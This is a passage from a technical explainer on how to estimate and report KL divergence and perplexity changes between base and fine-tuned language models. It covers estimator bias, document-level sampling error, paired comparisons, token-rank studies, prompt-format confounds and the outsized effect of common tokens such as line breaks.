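This can happen with a two-token vocabulary in which the base model gives one token a probability of 0.1 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.0001. The true reverse KL is 0.105 nats. In 1,000 samples from the fine-tuned model, there is a 90% chance that the token never appears, and the k3 average is then 0.005, a twentieth of the true value. If the token appears once, r is 1,000 for that sample and the average jumps to about 1.0, nearly ten times too high. Plain Monte Carlo gives 0.105 in the first case and 0.098 in the second. The k3 estimator is still unbiased, but its average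 is reliable only over a very large number of samples.

The low mean of 6.28 fits this pattern. Since k3 equals k1 + r − 1, and both used the same completions, r must have averaged about 0.52, although its expected value is 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability in computing r. A sample with too few of the rare negative reviews would also lower the average.

Their test is a harder case for k3 than some common uses. They calculated r for whole completions, and a completion's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so it can be far more extreme than any of them. Software that applies k3 to one token at a time avoids that multiplication, but the two-token example shows that the same failure can occur at a single position.

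The Rao–Blackwellized estimator needs only about half as many completions as plain Monte Carlo for the same precision. It adds little computation, because the model already computes its full next-token distribution to generate text, but it requires that distribution from both models. If a service returns only the log-probability of each generated token, the remaining options are k1 and k3, and k1 is safer when the fine-tuned model is far from its base.

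Amini and colleagues also multiplied k3's correction term by the best factor, as estimated from 1,000 samples, instead of adding the term in full. This removed the bias and the extreme noise, but the resulting estimate was no more precise than plain Monte Carlo.

### When the tokens come from another source

Both k1 and k3 are valid estimators only when the model named first in the KL generated the scored tokens. If the base model had generated the next word in the "court" example, k1 would average −0.097, which is minus the forward KL. k3 would average 0.083, which is neither the forward KL (0.097) nor the reverse KL (0.109). If a person wrote the text, k1 estimates the fall in log-perplexity from the base model to the fine-tuned one, and k3 has no simple interpretation.

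The mistake is easier to miss with k3. A researcher who sees a clearly negative average for k1 knows that something is wrong, but k3 is positive on any text, so its average always looks like a plausible divergence. The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* warns that the result on tokens from another source "no longer estimates either KL divergence". It also says that the library's SFT loss uses this formula to penalise drift from a reference model. SFT answers usually come from people or another model, so the penalty will generally not equal the KL in either direction.

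RL has a milder version of the problem. For efficiency, training software often generates a large batch of answers and updates the model several times on it, so the answers come from a slightly outdated version. Amini and colleagues correct for this by weighting each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. They note that several open-source libraries apply this weight but still use the old model's probability inside the logarithm. The result falls short of the true KL by the divergence between the current and old versions, which is small only if the model has changed little since generating the answers.

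The exact per-position KL doesn't depend on which token comes next, so it is correct after any prefix, whether a person or a model wrote it. On a fixed text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles, the only sampling error therefore comes from the choice of text.

### A few positions can dominate the mean

That error can still be large, because KL is spread very unevenly over positions. *mlx kld*, a program that compares models in Apple's MLX format, prints the standard deviation as well as the mean. Sample output from *mlx kld* covers two compressed versions of Qwen3.5-27B, both at about five bits per weight:

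| KL per token (nats) | Version oQ5 | Version 5bit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0093 | 0.0105 |
| Median | 0.0021 | 0.0023 |
| Standard deviation | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| 99th percentile | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Maximum | 2.03 | 4.07 |

The standard deviations are 7 and 11 times the means. These figures imply that the top 1% of positions supplied at least 20% of the mean for oQ5 and at least 29% for 5bit. The result from a small sample depends largely on whether it includes such positions. A single position with a KL of 4.07 adds 0.0004 to the mean over 10,000 tokens, a third of the gap between the two models.

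For a standard error of 10%, oQ5 would need about 5,200 independent tokens and 5bit about 11,900. Telling the two apart would take more tokens: if each model were measured on separate text, the gap of 0.0012 would reach two standard errors only at about 50,000 independent tokens per model.

### Why documents count for more than tokens

Per-token KL values from the same document are correlated. If fine-tuning changed how the model writes about medicine, the KL will tend to be higher throughout a medical article than throughout an article on football. A second token from the same article therefore adds less information than a token from a different article.

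The standard correction, for documents of equal length, is

effective number of tokens = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the total number of tokens, m is the number per document and ρ is the correlation between the KL values of two tokens in the same document. A ρ of 0.02 means that differences between documents account for 2% of the variance in per-token KL. That sounds negligible, but with 100 documents of 500 tokens the denominator is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98, and the 50,000 tokens are worth only about 4,550 independent ones. The true standard error is 3.3 times what a calculation on 50,000 independent tokens would give.

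| Documents | Tokens in each | Total tokens | Effective number at ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 4,550 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 25,250 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 | 45,540 |

Making the 100 documents ten times longer hardly helps, because a document never provides more information than 1/ρ independent tokens, or 50 in this example. Using ten times as many documents of the original length gives ten times the information. Cutting documents very short is also a poor idea, because it limits the comparison to predictions made with little context. The value of 0.02 is only an illustration. Real correlations depend on the text and the fine-tuning, and the formula does not account for neighbouring tokens often being more alike than distant ones.

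The same problem affects ordinary language model tests, where several questions may share a passage or the model may answer one question many times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes statistical methods for such cases. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements them, standard errors that account for repeated answers to one question can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

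Resampling by document, a form of the bootstrap, avoids having to estimate ρ at all. For a set of 100 documents, it works as follows:

1. Record the total KL and the number of tokens for each document.
2. Draw 100 documents at random from the set, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Divide the total KL of the drawn documents by their total number of tokens.
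4. Repeat the draw several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual tokens instead of whole documents would break up the documents and again make the estimate look more precise than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests models on several paraphrases of each question, and it likewise resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

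With only a dozen or so documents, the bootstrap range tends to be too narrow, and resampling cannot make up for a kind of text missing from the set. The range also does not cover differences between training runs. When Amini and colleagues repeated their RL training five times with plain Monte Carlo estimates, the final reward and KL varied significantly from run to run. A claim about a training method, rather than one fine-tuned model, therefore needs several runs as well as many documents.

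### Comparing models on the same text

Some texts are harder to predict than others for every model, which adds noise when two models are compared on different texts. Researchers can remove most of this noise by testing both models on the same documents and subtracting one model's result from the other's for each document.

llama.cpp's results for compressed versions of Llama 3 8B show how much this can help. The last column gives the standard error that would apply if the original and compressed models had been measured on separate texts of the same size:

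| Version | Perplexity | Increase over original | Standard error, same text | Standard error, separate texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (q8_0) | 6.234 | 0.0027 | 0.0010 | 0.054 |
| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 6.407 | 0.175 | 0.0046 | 0.054 |
| 2-bit (q2_K) | 9.752 | 3.52 | 0.034 | 0.074 |

Pairing makes the standard error about 53 times smaller for the 8-bit version. Without it, reaching the same precision would take about 2,800 times as much text. The gain falls to a factor of 12 at four bits and 2 at two bits, because the errors of less similar models are less correlated. Pairing may likewise help less with a heavily fine-tuned model than with a lightly tuned one.

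Pairing also works for test scores. If a model solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, its score has a standard error of 4 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's sampled answers. It finds that the right analysis can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments.

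To compare the KL of two models fine-tuned from the same base, researchers should compute both KLs on the same documents, subtract one from the other, and resample the differences by document. Overlapping error bars on the separate means don't rule out a real difference, because those bars include the variation between documents that the two models share.

### What llama.cpp's error bars cover

llama.cpp's perplexity tool prints an uncertainty next to almost every average, so it makes a good case for checking what such figures mean. Its source code, llama.cpp's *perplexity.cpp*, cuts the text into windows of 512 tokens by default and scores only the last 255 predictions in each, so the model always has at least 256 tokens of context. Besides the perplexity, the KL statistics and the share of matching top tokens, the tool reports the ratio and difference of the two models' perplexities and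 the change in the probability of the token that actually came next.

The llama.cpp documentation states that the uncertainty on the mean KL assumes per-token values follow a Gaussian distribution. The actual values do not, since most are close to zero and a few are very large. With enough text this matters little, because the average of many independent values is approximately Gaussian even when the values themselves are not. The reported uncertainties imply that the tool scored about 144,000 tokens for Llama 3.

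More importantly, the code treats all those tokens as independent. For the common 4-bit version, it gives a mean KL of 0.0313 ± 0.0002. If ρ were 0.02 within each window, the uncertainty would be about 0.0006, or 2% of the mean, and somewhat more if neighbouring windows from the same article are also correlated. That would still be precise enough to distinguish four bits from five, but not to rank two 4-bit formats, q4_0 and q4_1, whose means are 0.0719 and 0.0717. The tool compares one model at a time with the original and prints only summary statistics, so a paired comparison of two compressed models requires saving the per-token values separately.

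Small prompt sets are much less reliable. In a comparison of compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B, one 6-bit version was roughly 14% ahead of another on mean KL over about 50 short prompts, but 3% behind over 32 passages of 2,048 tokens from Wikitext-2. The 8-bit version had a mean KL of about 0.0016 on the short prompts and 0.0139 on the long passages, nearly nine times as much. Sample size only partly explains these differences, because the short prompts also gave the models less context and covered different material.

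### Reporting percentiles

Percentiles can rank two models differently from the mean. In the *mlx kld* output, oQ5 is closer to the original by mean and maximum KL, but 5bit is closer by 99th percentile. A median is steadier than a mean, for KL as for cross-entropy, but it doesn't reflect the largest divergences from the original.

llama.cpp also gives percentiles for the change in the probability of the token that actually came next. Its documentation suggests checking whether they are symmetric. If gains and losses are about equally large, compression has mostly added noise, and if the losses are larger, the model has got worse. For the 8-bit Llama 3, the 1st and 99th percentiles are −3.7 and +3.5 percentage points. For the 4-bit version they are −19.6 and +12.1, so the large losses clearly outweigh the large gains.

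Extreme percentiles take more data to estimate reliably than the mean does. In a sample of 5,000 tokens, only 50 lie above the 99th percentile and only 5 above the 99.9th, and those 5 may all come from one document. Maxima are even harder to compare, because a larger sample tends to have a larger maximum even if the models haven't changed.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose fine-tuning has left a model almost unchanged except on one prompt in 10,000, where it behaves quite differently and the KL averages 5 nats per token. If all answers are about equally long, that behaviour adds 5/10,000 = 0.0005 nats to the overall mean. This is slightly less than the 0.00055 nats measured with llama.cpp when Llama 3 was compared with a rounded record of its own token probabilities, so nobody would notice the behaviour in the mean, even with unlimited data.

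If a behaviour occurs on one in 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 99% chance (0.9999^100) of missing it. One study of forgetting estimated KL from 100 examples. If a sample of that size does include one such prompt, the behaviour adds 0.05 to the mean KL, a hundred times its true contribution. About 30,000 random prompts are needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If a behaviour does not appear in 100 random prompts, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs on fewer than about 3% of prompts.

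It is usually more efficient to test for such behaviour directly. If there is reason to think that a model changed on, for example, legal questions or requests in a particular language, a few hundred prompts of that kind will reveal far more than thousands of random ones. Their KL should be reported separately, because averaging it with the rest would hide the change.

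## Surveys of existing base and fine-tuned models

Developers have published many fine-tuned models along with their base models, so researchers can measure the effect of fine-tuning without training any models. Surveys of these pairs show how large the changes usually are and which tokens they affect. The surveys are weaker evidence about what causes these changes, because published models differ in training data, method and duration all at once.

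### A scale for distances between models

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* covers 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The median KL within a pair is 0.40 bits per byte of text. The same method gives figures for other kinds of comparison:

| Models compared | Median KL (bits per byte) | Mean KL |
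|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Same design, trained from different random starting points | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Base and fine-tuned | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Original and 8-bit version | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Random pairs of the same type, such as two Llama 2 models | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 | 5.3 |

The first two rows come from Pythia, a family of research models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. A fine-tuned model is typically closer to its own base model than to another model of the same type, and much closer than to a model of a different type. But the mean for fine-tuning is nearly four times the median, with a standard deviation of 3.6, because a few pairs are very far apart. The median is therefore a poor estimate of how much any particular model has changed.

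### How the scale estimates KL

The researchers took 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of English text, with an average length of 972 bytes. For each model they recorded one number per passage, the log-probability of the whole passage. These 10,000 numbers form the model's log-likelihood vector. They then subtracted each model's average from its own vector and estimated the KL between two models as

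KL ≈ ½ × average over passages of (first model's centred value − second model's centred value)²

This is half the variance, across passages, of the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. The researchers also subtract each passage's average over all models, but that average cancels out in a comparison of two models. Dividing by 972 × ln 2 converts the result from nats per passage to bits per byte.

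If the first model generated the passages, the average log ratio is the whole-text KL, and if the two models are also close together, the variance of the log ratio is about twice that. The formula therefore estimates the KL as half the variance. The method avoids storing full distributions and works for models with different tokenizers.

However, the estimate can differ greatly from a directly computed per-token KL. One reason is that subtracting each model's average log-probability removes any change that is the same for every passage. If fine-tuning made all 10,000 passages 10 nats less probable, the estimate would be zero, even though the model's predictions had changed. The subtraction removes the average change in log-probability, which determines the change in perplexity.

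Second, small changes in the same direction throughout a passage add up before the formula squares them. Suppose each passage has 250 tokens and the base model gives every token that occurs a probability of 0.5. Fine-tuning raises this to 0.526 in half the passages and lowers it to 0.476 in the other half. Each token's log-probability then rises or falls by 0.05 nats and each passage's by 12.5 nats, so half the variance is 78 nats, or 0.12 bits per byte. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, the per-token forward KL is about 0.0013 nats, or 0.3 nats per passage. This is 0.0005 bits per byte, less than 1/200 of the estimate from the log-likelihood vectors.

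The figures for 8-bit models suggest that this matters in practice. At four bytes per token, the mean KL of llama.cpp's 8-bit Llama 3 is about 0.0005 bits per byte, whereas the survey's median for 8-bit models is 0.44, nearly 900 times as much. Some of the gap must come from differences in the models, texts and quantization methods. But the survey found that 8-bit quantization changed the passages' log-probabilities in almost the same pattern for eight Llama 2 models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means identical patterns). One would expect this if quantization makes whole passages easier or harder to predict, as in the example.

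The survey's figures can be compared with each other because they all use the same passages and formula. A different sample of passages from the Pile gave nearly the same ordering of distances between Pythia checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.99. The survey did not include passages from other domains. A model fine-tuned on Japanese or on medical notes might look close to its base model on the Pile but far from it on text like its fine-tuning data.

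### Replaying a chat model's answers

One number per passage cannot locate a change within the passage. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, devised a simple way to do so for chat models, using the rank of each token in place of KL:

1. The chat model answers a question, always choosing its most likely next token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the chat model's answer up to that point.
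3. The base model's probabilities put all tokens in order, and the researchers note the rank of the token that the chat model chose.

Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the fine-tuned model's chosen token ranks first for the base model, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. In 1,000 answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% marginal, and 7.8% shifted. Across three pairs of base and fine-tuned models, two trained with SFT alone and one also with human feedback, they reported that 5–7% of positions were shifted.

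The words that shifted most often included "However", "Here", "Thank" and "sorry". Facts tended to be at unshifted positions. In an answer about dog breeds, for example, the base model also ranked the correct breed, "Chihuahua", first when given the chat model's opening words. Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that the knowledge in its answers comes from pretraining. In their web summary, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023), stylistic tokens make up 5–8% of positions, about the same share as shifted tokens.

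A list of the most frequent shifted words is weak support for such a broad claim. "However" can occur in an answer on any subject, while a particular name, date or dose may occur in only one answer out of 1,000. Even if half of all shifted tokens were facts, common words would probably still top the list. Some of the words that Lin and colleagues count as stylistic also determine the content of what follows. For example, an answer that opens with "sorry" or "cannot" is probably a refusal.

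The 77.7% measures how often the base model matches the chat model's choice when given the chat model's preceding words, including any it would not have chosen. It is not the share of the answer that the base model would have written by itself. If positions were independent, the base model would have an 8% chance of matching the chat model's choices for ten tokens in a row (0.777^10). The chance is probably lower at the start of an answer, where the differences are largest. Lin and colleagues also computed the KL at each position and found that it fell as the answer went on.

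The stronger evidence in "The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" comes from a test that involved no fine-tuning. Base models received a fixed prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant. On 1,000 varied requests, the prompted versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b matched or beat the fine-tuned versions in ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. Those base models must already have had most of the knowledge the requests called for. The test does not rule out that fine-tuning adds knowledge in other cases, such as training on a specialist subject.

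### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, used the same categories to compare two kinds of fine-tuning. They turned programming-contest problems into everyday reasoning questions and trained models on them, with SFT in some runs and RL in others. They then replayed the trained models' answers to reasoning and mathematics questions through the models they had started from:

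| Fine-tuned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| After SFT (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| After RL (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The first two rows measure change from different starting points. Llama-2-7b-chat's base model had only been pretrained, so its row covers all the training that made it an assistant. Zhang and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions, and their SFT still shifted almost as large a share of tokens.

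The difference between SFT and RL is much larger. After SFT, about one token in 18 fell outside the starting model's top three, compared with one in 500 after RL. One likely reason is that the SFT examples included reasoning written with the help of another model, so training pulled the model towards unfamiliar wording. In RL, the model learned from its own answers, and a small penalty discouraged drift from the starting model. During one RL run, the smoothed estimate of KL from the starting model stayed below 0.004.

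SFT also ran for more steps than RL (about 1,500 versus 190) and used five times the learning rate. Part of the gap in the table could therefore come from these settings rather than from the difference between SFT and RL. A fairer test would compare SFT and RL models that had improved equally on the task, or vary the learning rate and number of steps for both.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the words that shifted after SFT included "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid", while those that shifted after RL included "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". They infer that SFT largely taught the model how to phrase its answers, while RL changed how it reasons. The words hardly support such a clear division, because "algorithm" could be part of a calculation and "determined" could be a matter of phrasing. Researchers would need to swap tokens between the two models to find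 out whether the few tokens that RL shifts are responsible for better answers.

*Think Outside the Policy* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary RL with a version in which one of the eight answers to a training question could come from a prompt that included a worked example. Huang and colleagues plotted each RL model's perplexity on every problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Doubling the number of answers per question in ordinary RL left perplexity about the same, whereas the worked examples lowered it on many problems. They took this as a sign that the model had moved towards the experts' way of solving problems. That inference holds only if the scored text came from experts and not from the models themselves.

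The token ranks showed that all the methods had similar shares of shifted tokens over the first 60% of an answer. After that, the share fell steeply with ordinary RL and more slowly with worked examples. Some decline is expected with any method, since the end of a solution often repeats results already in the text, but that would not explain the difference between methods.

### What ranks leave out

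A rank records only where the fine-tuned model's first choice stands in the base model's order. It takes no account of how far apart the probabilities are, so it can disagree with KL in both directions:

| Base probabilities | Fine-tuned probabilities | Category | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.99, 0.01 | Unshifted | 1.57 |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | Marginal | 0.0008 |
| 0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.195, 0.195, 0.195, 0.195, 0.22 | Shifted | 0.003 |

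In the first row, fine-tuning turns a near tie into near certainty. A user who samples from the model would notice the difference, but the rank is the same as if nothing had changed. In the third row, a very small change in probability moves the fifth-ranked token to first. The position counts as shifted even though its KL is about 1/500 of that in the first row.

A high share of unshifted positions therefore shows only that the two models usually have the same first choice when continuing the fine-tuned model's text. They could still differ greatly in confidence or in their second choices. The chat model's answers in these studies also contain only its top choice at each position, so they leave out the less likely paths it would sometimes take when sampling.

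A few extreme positions can dominate an average KL but have little effect on a rank-based count of shifted positions. Assigning positions to the three categories also requires only the base model's top three tokens and the fine-tuned model's answer, not the full distributions. When the full distributions are available, reporting the average KL within each category would show whether the unshifted positions have stayed the same.

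### True and false claims

Researchers can also group tokens by what they mean. Prasad and colleagues, who used RL to make Gemma-3-12B-IT state fewer falsehoods, tested whether training had changed the model mainly where it tended to be wrong. They collected long factual answers and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out the individual claims and check them by web search. They averaged the per-token KL between the base and fine-tuned models separately over supported and unsupported claims. Both kinds of claim came from the same answers, so differences in subject or length could not easily explain any difference in KL.

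The average KL was 10–20% higher on unsupported claims, whether the base model or the fine-tuned model wrote the answer. Without any corrections added to its answers, the fine-tuned model also made about 10% fewer unsupported claims, down from 17.5 per answer to roughly 16. The total number of claims stayed at about 63, so the model had not simply become more cautious. Prasad and colleagues think the KL result supports the view that training mostly changed the model where it should, though they note that the result varied widely between training runs.

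The difference could also arise without any targeting. A model is often less certain when it makes a false claim, and the same adjustment to its raw scores changes an uncertain prediction more. Suppose there are two possible tokens and training raises the raw score of the first by 0.5. The forward KL is 0.031 nats if the base model gave that token a probability of 0.5, but 0.005 nats if the probability was 0.95. Even training on an unrelated task could therefore produce a higher KL on false claims.

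Two further comparisons would help tell these explanations apart. One would match supported and unsupported claims by how uncertain the base model was about them. The other would repeat the measurement on a model trained with a reward unrelated to factual accuracy. If the difference remained after matching but disappeared with the unrelated reward, training would be the more likely cause.

### Prompt format as a confound

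Pretrained models are normally prompted with plain text, and chat models with a template in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's answer. A base model may never have been trained on those markers, so if both models get the template, part of the measured KL may come from the base model processing an unfamiliar format. If both get plain text, the format is unusual for the chat model instead.

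A base model's predictions can depend strongly on the prompt's format, as Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) show in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They tested how well 120 pairs of base and chat models predicted people's decisions in bargaining and other games. The prompt described the game so far and ended with an unfinished line of structured data, with a blank for the decision. Base models gave the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject", a combined probability of about 90%. This fell below 10% when the researchers replaced that line with a looser ending.

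Shapira and colleagues did not measure KL, but these percentages set a minimum for it. Dividing the vocabulary into decision tokens and all other tokens gives

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76 nats

The KL over the full vocabulary is at least 1.76 nats. This is the divergence between a base model's predictions under two prompt formats, with no training involved. Makovska and Fletcher measured an average KL of 0.184 nats between their fine-tuned Qwen-14B and its base model. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 1.76 nats applies only to the token right after the changed ending, while 0.184 is an average over many positions. Shapira and colleagues also did not test whether format generally changes predictions more than training does. But if a study scores only a short answer, a single position like this can account for much of the measured KL.

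Rescaling the decision tokens' probabilities hides how little probability a model gave them in total, just as it does with top-k truncation. A base model that gave "accept" and "reject" 4% each would look the same as one that gave them 45% each, because both would be rescaled to 50% each. Shapira and colleagues therefore excluded any pair in which either model gave the decision tokens a total of less than 80% on average. A study that computes KL over a few answer tokens needs a similar check.

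They also tested whether format could explain their main result, that base models predicted people's decisions better than chat models did. When each model received its usual format, the base model won 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. Format alone therefore can't explain the base models' advantage. It may have increased the advantage, but the three ratios don't all come from the same set of usable comparisons.

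The same concern applies to replayed answers. Lin and colleagues found the largest KL at the start of an answer, where a base model has little evidence that the text is an assistant's reply. After a sentence or two, it can infer the format from the answer itself, so KL should fall if much of the early difference came from format. Their success with three example answers fits this explanation, since those examples gave the base model the same information in advance. Format was probably less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues and Prasad and colleagues, who started from models already trained to follow instructions.

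Giving each model its usual format reflects how people use the two models, but the KL then compares predictions made after different prefixes. To separate the effect of training from that of format, a study can score the same answers in plain text and with the template. It would compute the KL between the two models in each format, then the KL between the base model's predictions in the two formats. If the KL between the models is similar in both formats and much larger than the base model's KL across formats, format is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference. Reporting the first few tokens of each answer separately would show how much of the average depends on them.

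## Domain training experiments and the tokens that distort the average

Formatting can distort a comparison even when both models receive a prompt in a familiar format. Line breaks, punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" are common in texts on every subject. A change in how well a model predicts these domain-independent tokens can affect the average more than everything it has learned about a subject.

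### Why common tokens dominate the average

Both KL and the change in log-perplexity are averages over positions, so we can split either one by the kind of token that comes next in the text:

overall average = Σ over kinds of token (share of positions × average for that kind)

Each kind of token counts toward the average in proportion to how often it occurs. In *Paloma*, a collection of test texts from 546 domains, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) added up the surprisal of the model Pythia-7B for each entry in its vocabulary. Common entries were easier to predict on average, but they occurred so often that 5% of the vocabulary accounted for about half of the total surprisal. Pythia-7B had a lower perplexity than the smaller Pythia-1B in every domain, yet the smaller model was better at predicting between 8.5% and 32.1% of vocabulary entries, depending on the source of the text.

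Formatting can affect perplexity far more than most fine-tuning does. One model that Magnusson and colleagues trained on filtered web pages had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another, a difference in loss of about 10 nats per token. The collections overlap in subject, but the second contained a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset formulas.

A mean KL can mislead in a different way. Suppose that a domain word comes next at 10% of positions and that the KL there is 0.5 nats, while at the other 90% it is 0.01. The mean is

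0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059 nats

The mean is nearly six times the KL at most positions and less than an eighth of the KL at the domain words. The domain words supply 85% of the total here, but you can't tell that from the mean alone.

Formatting can also produce high KL, so looking only at the positions with the highest values does not solve the problem. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tried this to find differences in behaviour between two models. It scored positions using the KL over the 20 most likely tokens and the entropies of the two distributions, then drew 20 short continuations from each model at the highest-scoring positions. Most of the differences were in formatting or minor wording, such as whether a formula began with one dollar sign or two.

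### Training on one subject at a time

In *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024) came across the effect of line breaks while studying whether further training on a single subject still helps a model already trained on much of the internet. They used OLMo-1B, LLaMA-7B and three sizes of GPT-2, all small and old by current standards. The training texts came from M2D2, a collection of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers sorted into more than 200 domains. They trained each model for one pass through the training text of one domain and compared its perplexity on test text from the same domain before and after.

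The analysis covered 20 domains, half from Wikipedia and half scientific. Perplexity fell in scientific domains such as nuclear physics and superconductivity, as expected. But it rose in Wikipedia domains such as agriculture and philosophy, even though the models had just trained on text of the same kind. Larger models generally changed less.

To look for a cause, Öncel and colleagues converted text samples into numerical vectors and measured how close each domain was to the models' original training data. The Wikipedia domains were closer, so the researchers suggest that further training is more likely to do harm when the new text resembles the original data. However, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers also differ in layout, vocabulary and length, and any of these could produce the same split.

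In some Wikipedia domains, the loss rose even on the first 3% of the training text, which suggests a problem with the training itself. Overfitting would normally lower the loss on text the model has trained on. A learning rate that was too high could explain the rise, as could a difference in how the training and scoring code handled line breaks, but the study does not test either explanation.

The researchers then computed OLMo-1B's loss on each token in 128 chunks of 4,096 tokens, before and after training, and grouped the losses by token. Single and double line breaks, which made up a substantial part of the text, had become much harder to predict, whatever the training domain. Training on high-energy physics improved predictions of tokens such as "asymptotic" and "projections" but worsened those of tokens such as "specifically" and "complete". Öncel and colleagues concluded that most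 of the increase in perplexity came from a handful of tokens unrelated to any domain.

Predictions of line breaks got worse in every domain, so line breaks alone cannot explain why perplexity rose on Wikipedia but fell on scientific papers. Compared with Wikipedia, the scientific papers must have had fewer line breaks, smaller losses on each one, or larger gains on other tokens. Öncel and colleagues do not report the change in perplexity with line breaks excluded, which would have shown how much line breaks mattered.

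The 20 domains in the study were the ones where perplexity had improved or worsened most, so the results do not show how common the problem is. The token analysis covers only OLMo-1B, and the study did not test whether the models became better or worse at any task.

More recently, *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) trained three models on 50 million tokens of domain text. With LoRA adapters, perplexity followed the usual pattern, falling substantially on the training domain but rising on other text, by 4.1% and 19.4% for two of the three models. Without a breakdown by token, it is unclear whether those two models got worse at general subjects or only at general formatting.

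### How line breaks can reverse the result

Suppose that 10% of the tokens in a medical text are domain words and 5% are line breaks. Fine-tuning lowers the average surprisal of the domain words by 0.3 nats, raises that of the line breaks by 0.8 nats, and leaves all other tokens unchanged. Then

change in log-perplexity = 0.10 × (−0.3) + 0.05 × 0.8 = +0.01

Perplexity rises by 1%, although the model now predicts the medical vocabulary better. With the same two models and the same share of domain words, the result depends on how many line breaks the test text contains:

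| Line breaks as a share of tokens | Change in log-perplexity | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.014 | −1.4% |
| 3.75% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | +0.010 | +1.0% |
| 10% | +0.050 | +5.1% |

Removing blank lines from the test text could therefore turn an apparent failure into an apparent success. It is just as easy to mistake better prediction of line breaks for medical knowledge. If fine-tuning lowered the average loss on line breaks by 0.8 nats and changed nothing else, perplexity on the text with 5% line breaks would fall by about 4%, even though the model had learned nothing about medicine.

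### Topic and style

Line breaks are an extreme example of how a model can improve its predictions without learning many new facts. Domain texts tend to share a topic and a writing style, and a model can learn to expect both. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, tried to measure how much each contributes. They trained GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models on up to a million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

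To separate topic, style and facts, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts, changing one of the three at a time. An abstract on vaccines for kidney transplant patients, for example, became a study of grey tones in painting with the same sentence structure. Other versions kept the medical content but presented it as casual conversation or rap. To change the facts, ChatGPT replaced the biomedical terms with other biomedical terms chosen at random. For each kind of rewrite, Zhang and Wu calculated

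preference for the original = average ln p(original) − average ln p(rewritten)

If this value grows during training, the model increasingly favours the feature that the rewrite removed. They also rewrote 1,000 general web pages to study what the models lost.

Topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on PubMed and most of the deterioration on web pages, while facts accounted for only a small part of either. Results were similar for court opinions and reviews of car products, though the shift in style was weaker for the reviews, which are written in more varied styles.

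The preferences for topic and style were strongest in the first ten or so tokens of a text, where the models learned them within the first 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. They were much weaker after the first 100 tokens but persisted to the end of the text. Factual learning was slower and more evenly spread. A higher learning rate strengthened the preferences without speeding up factual learning. Fine-tuning may therefore show a large effect on a test set of very short texts, mostly because the model has learned which topics and style are likely.

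The models may have learned many important facts despite the small share for facts. A correct dose may occupy one or two tokens in an abstract of several hundred, so learning it hardly changes the total, just as domain words can have little effect on an average. The three categories also overlap. Zhang and Wu point out that technical terms belong to both content and style. A random replacement for a fact may also be unlikely for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA 2 13B had a perplexity of 5.66 on the original abstracts and 9.29 on those with altered facts.

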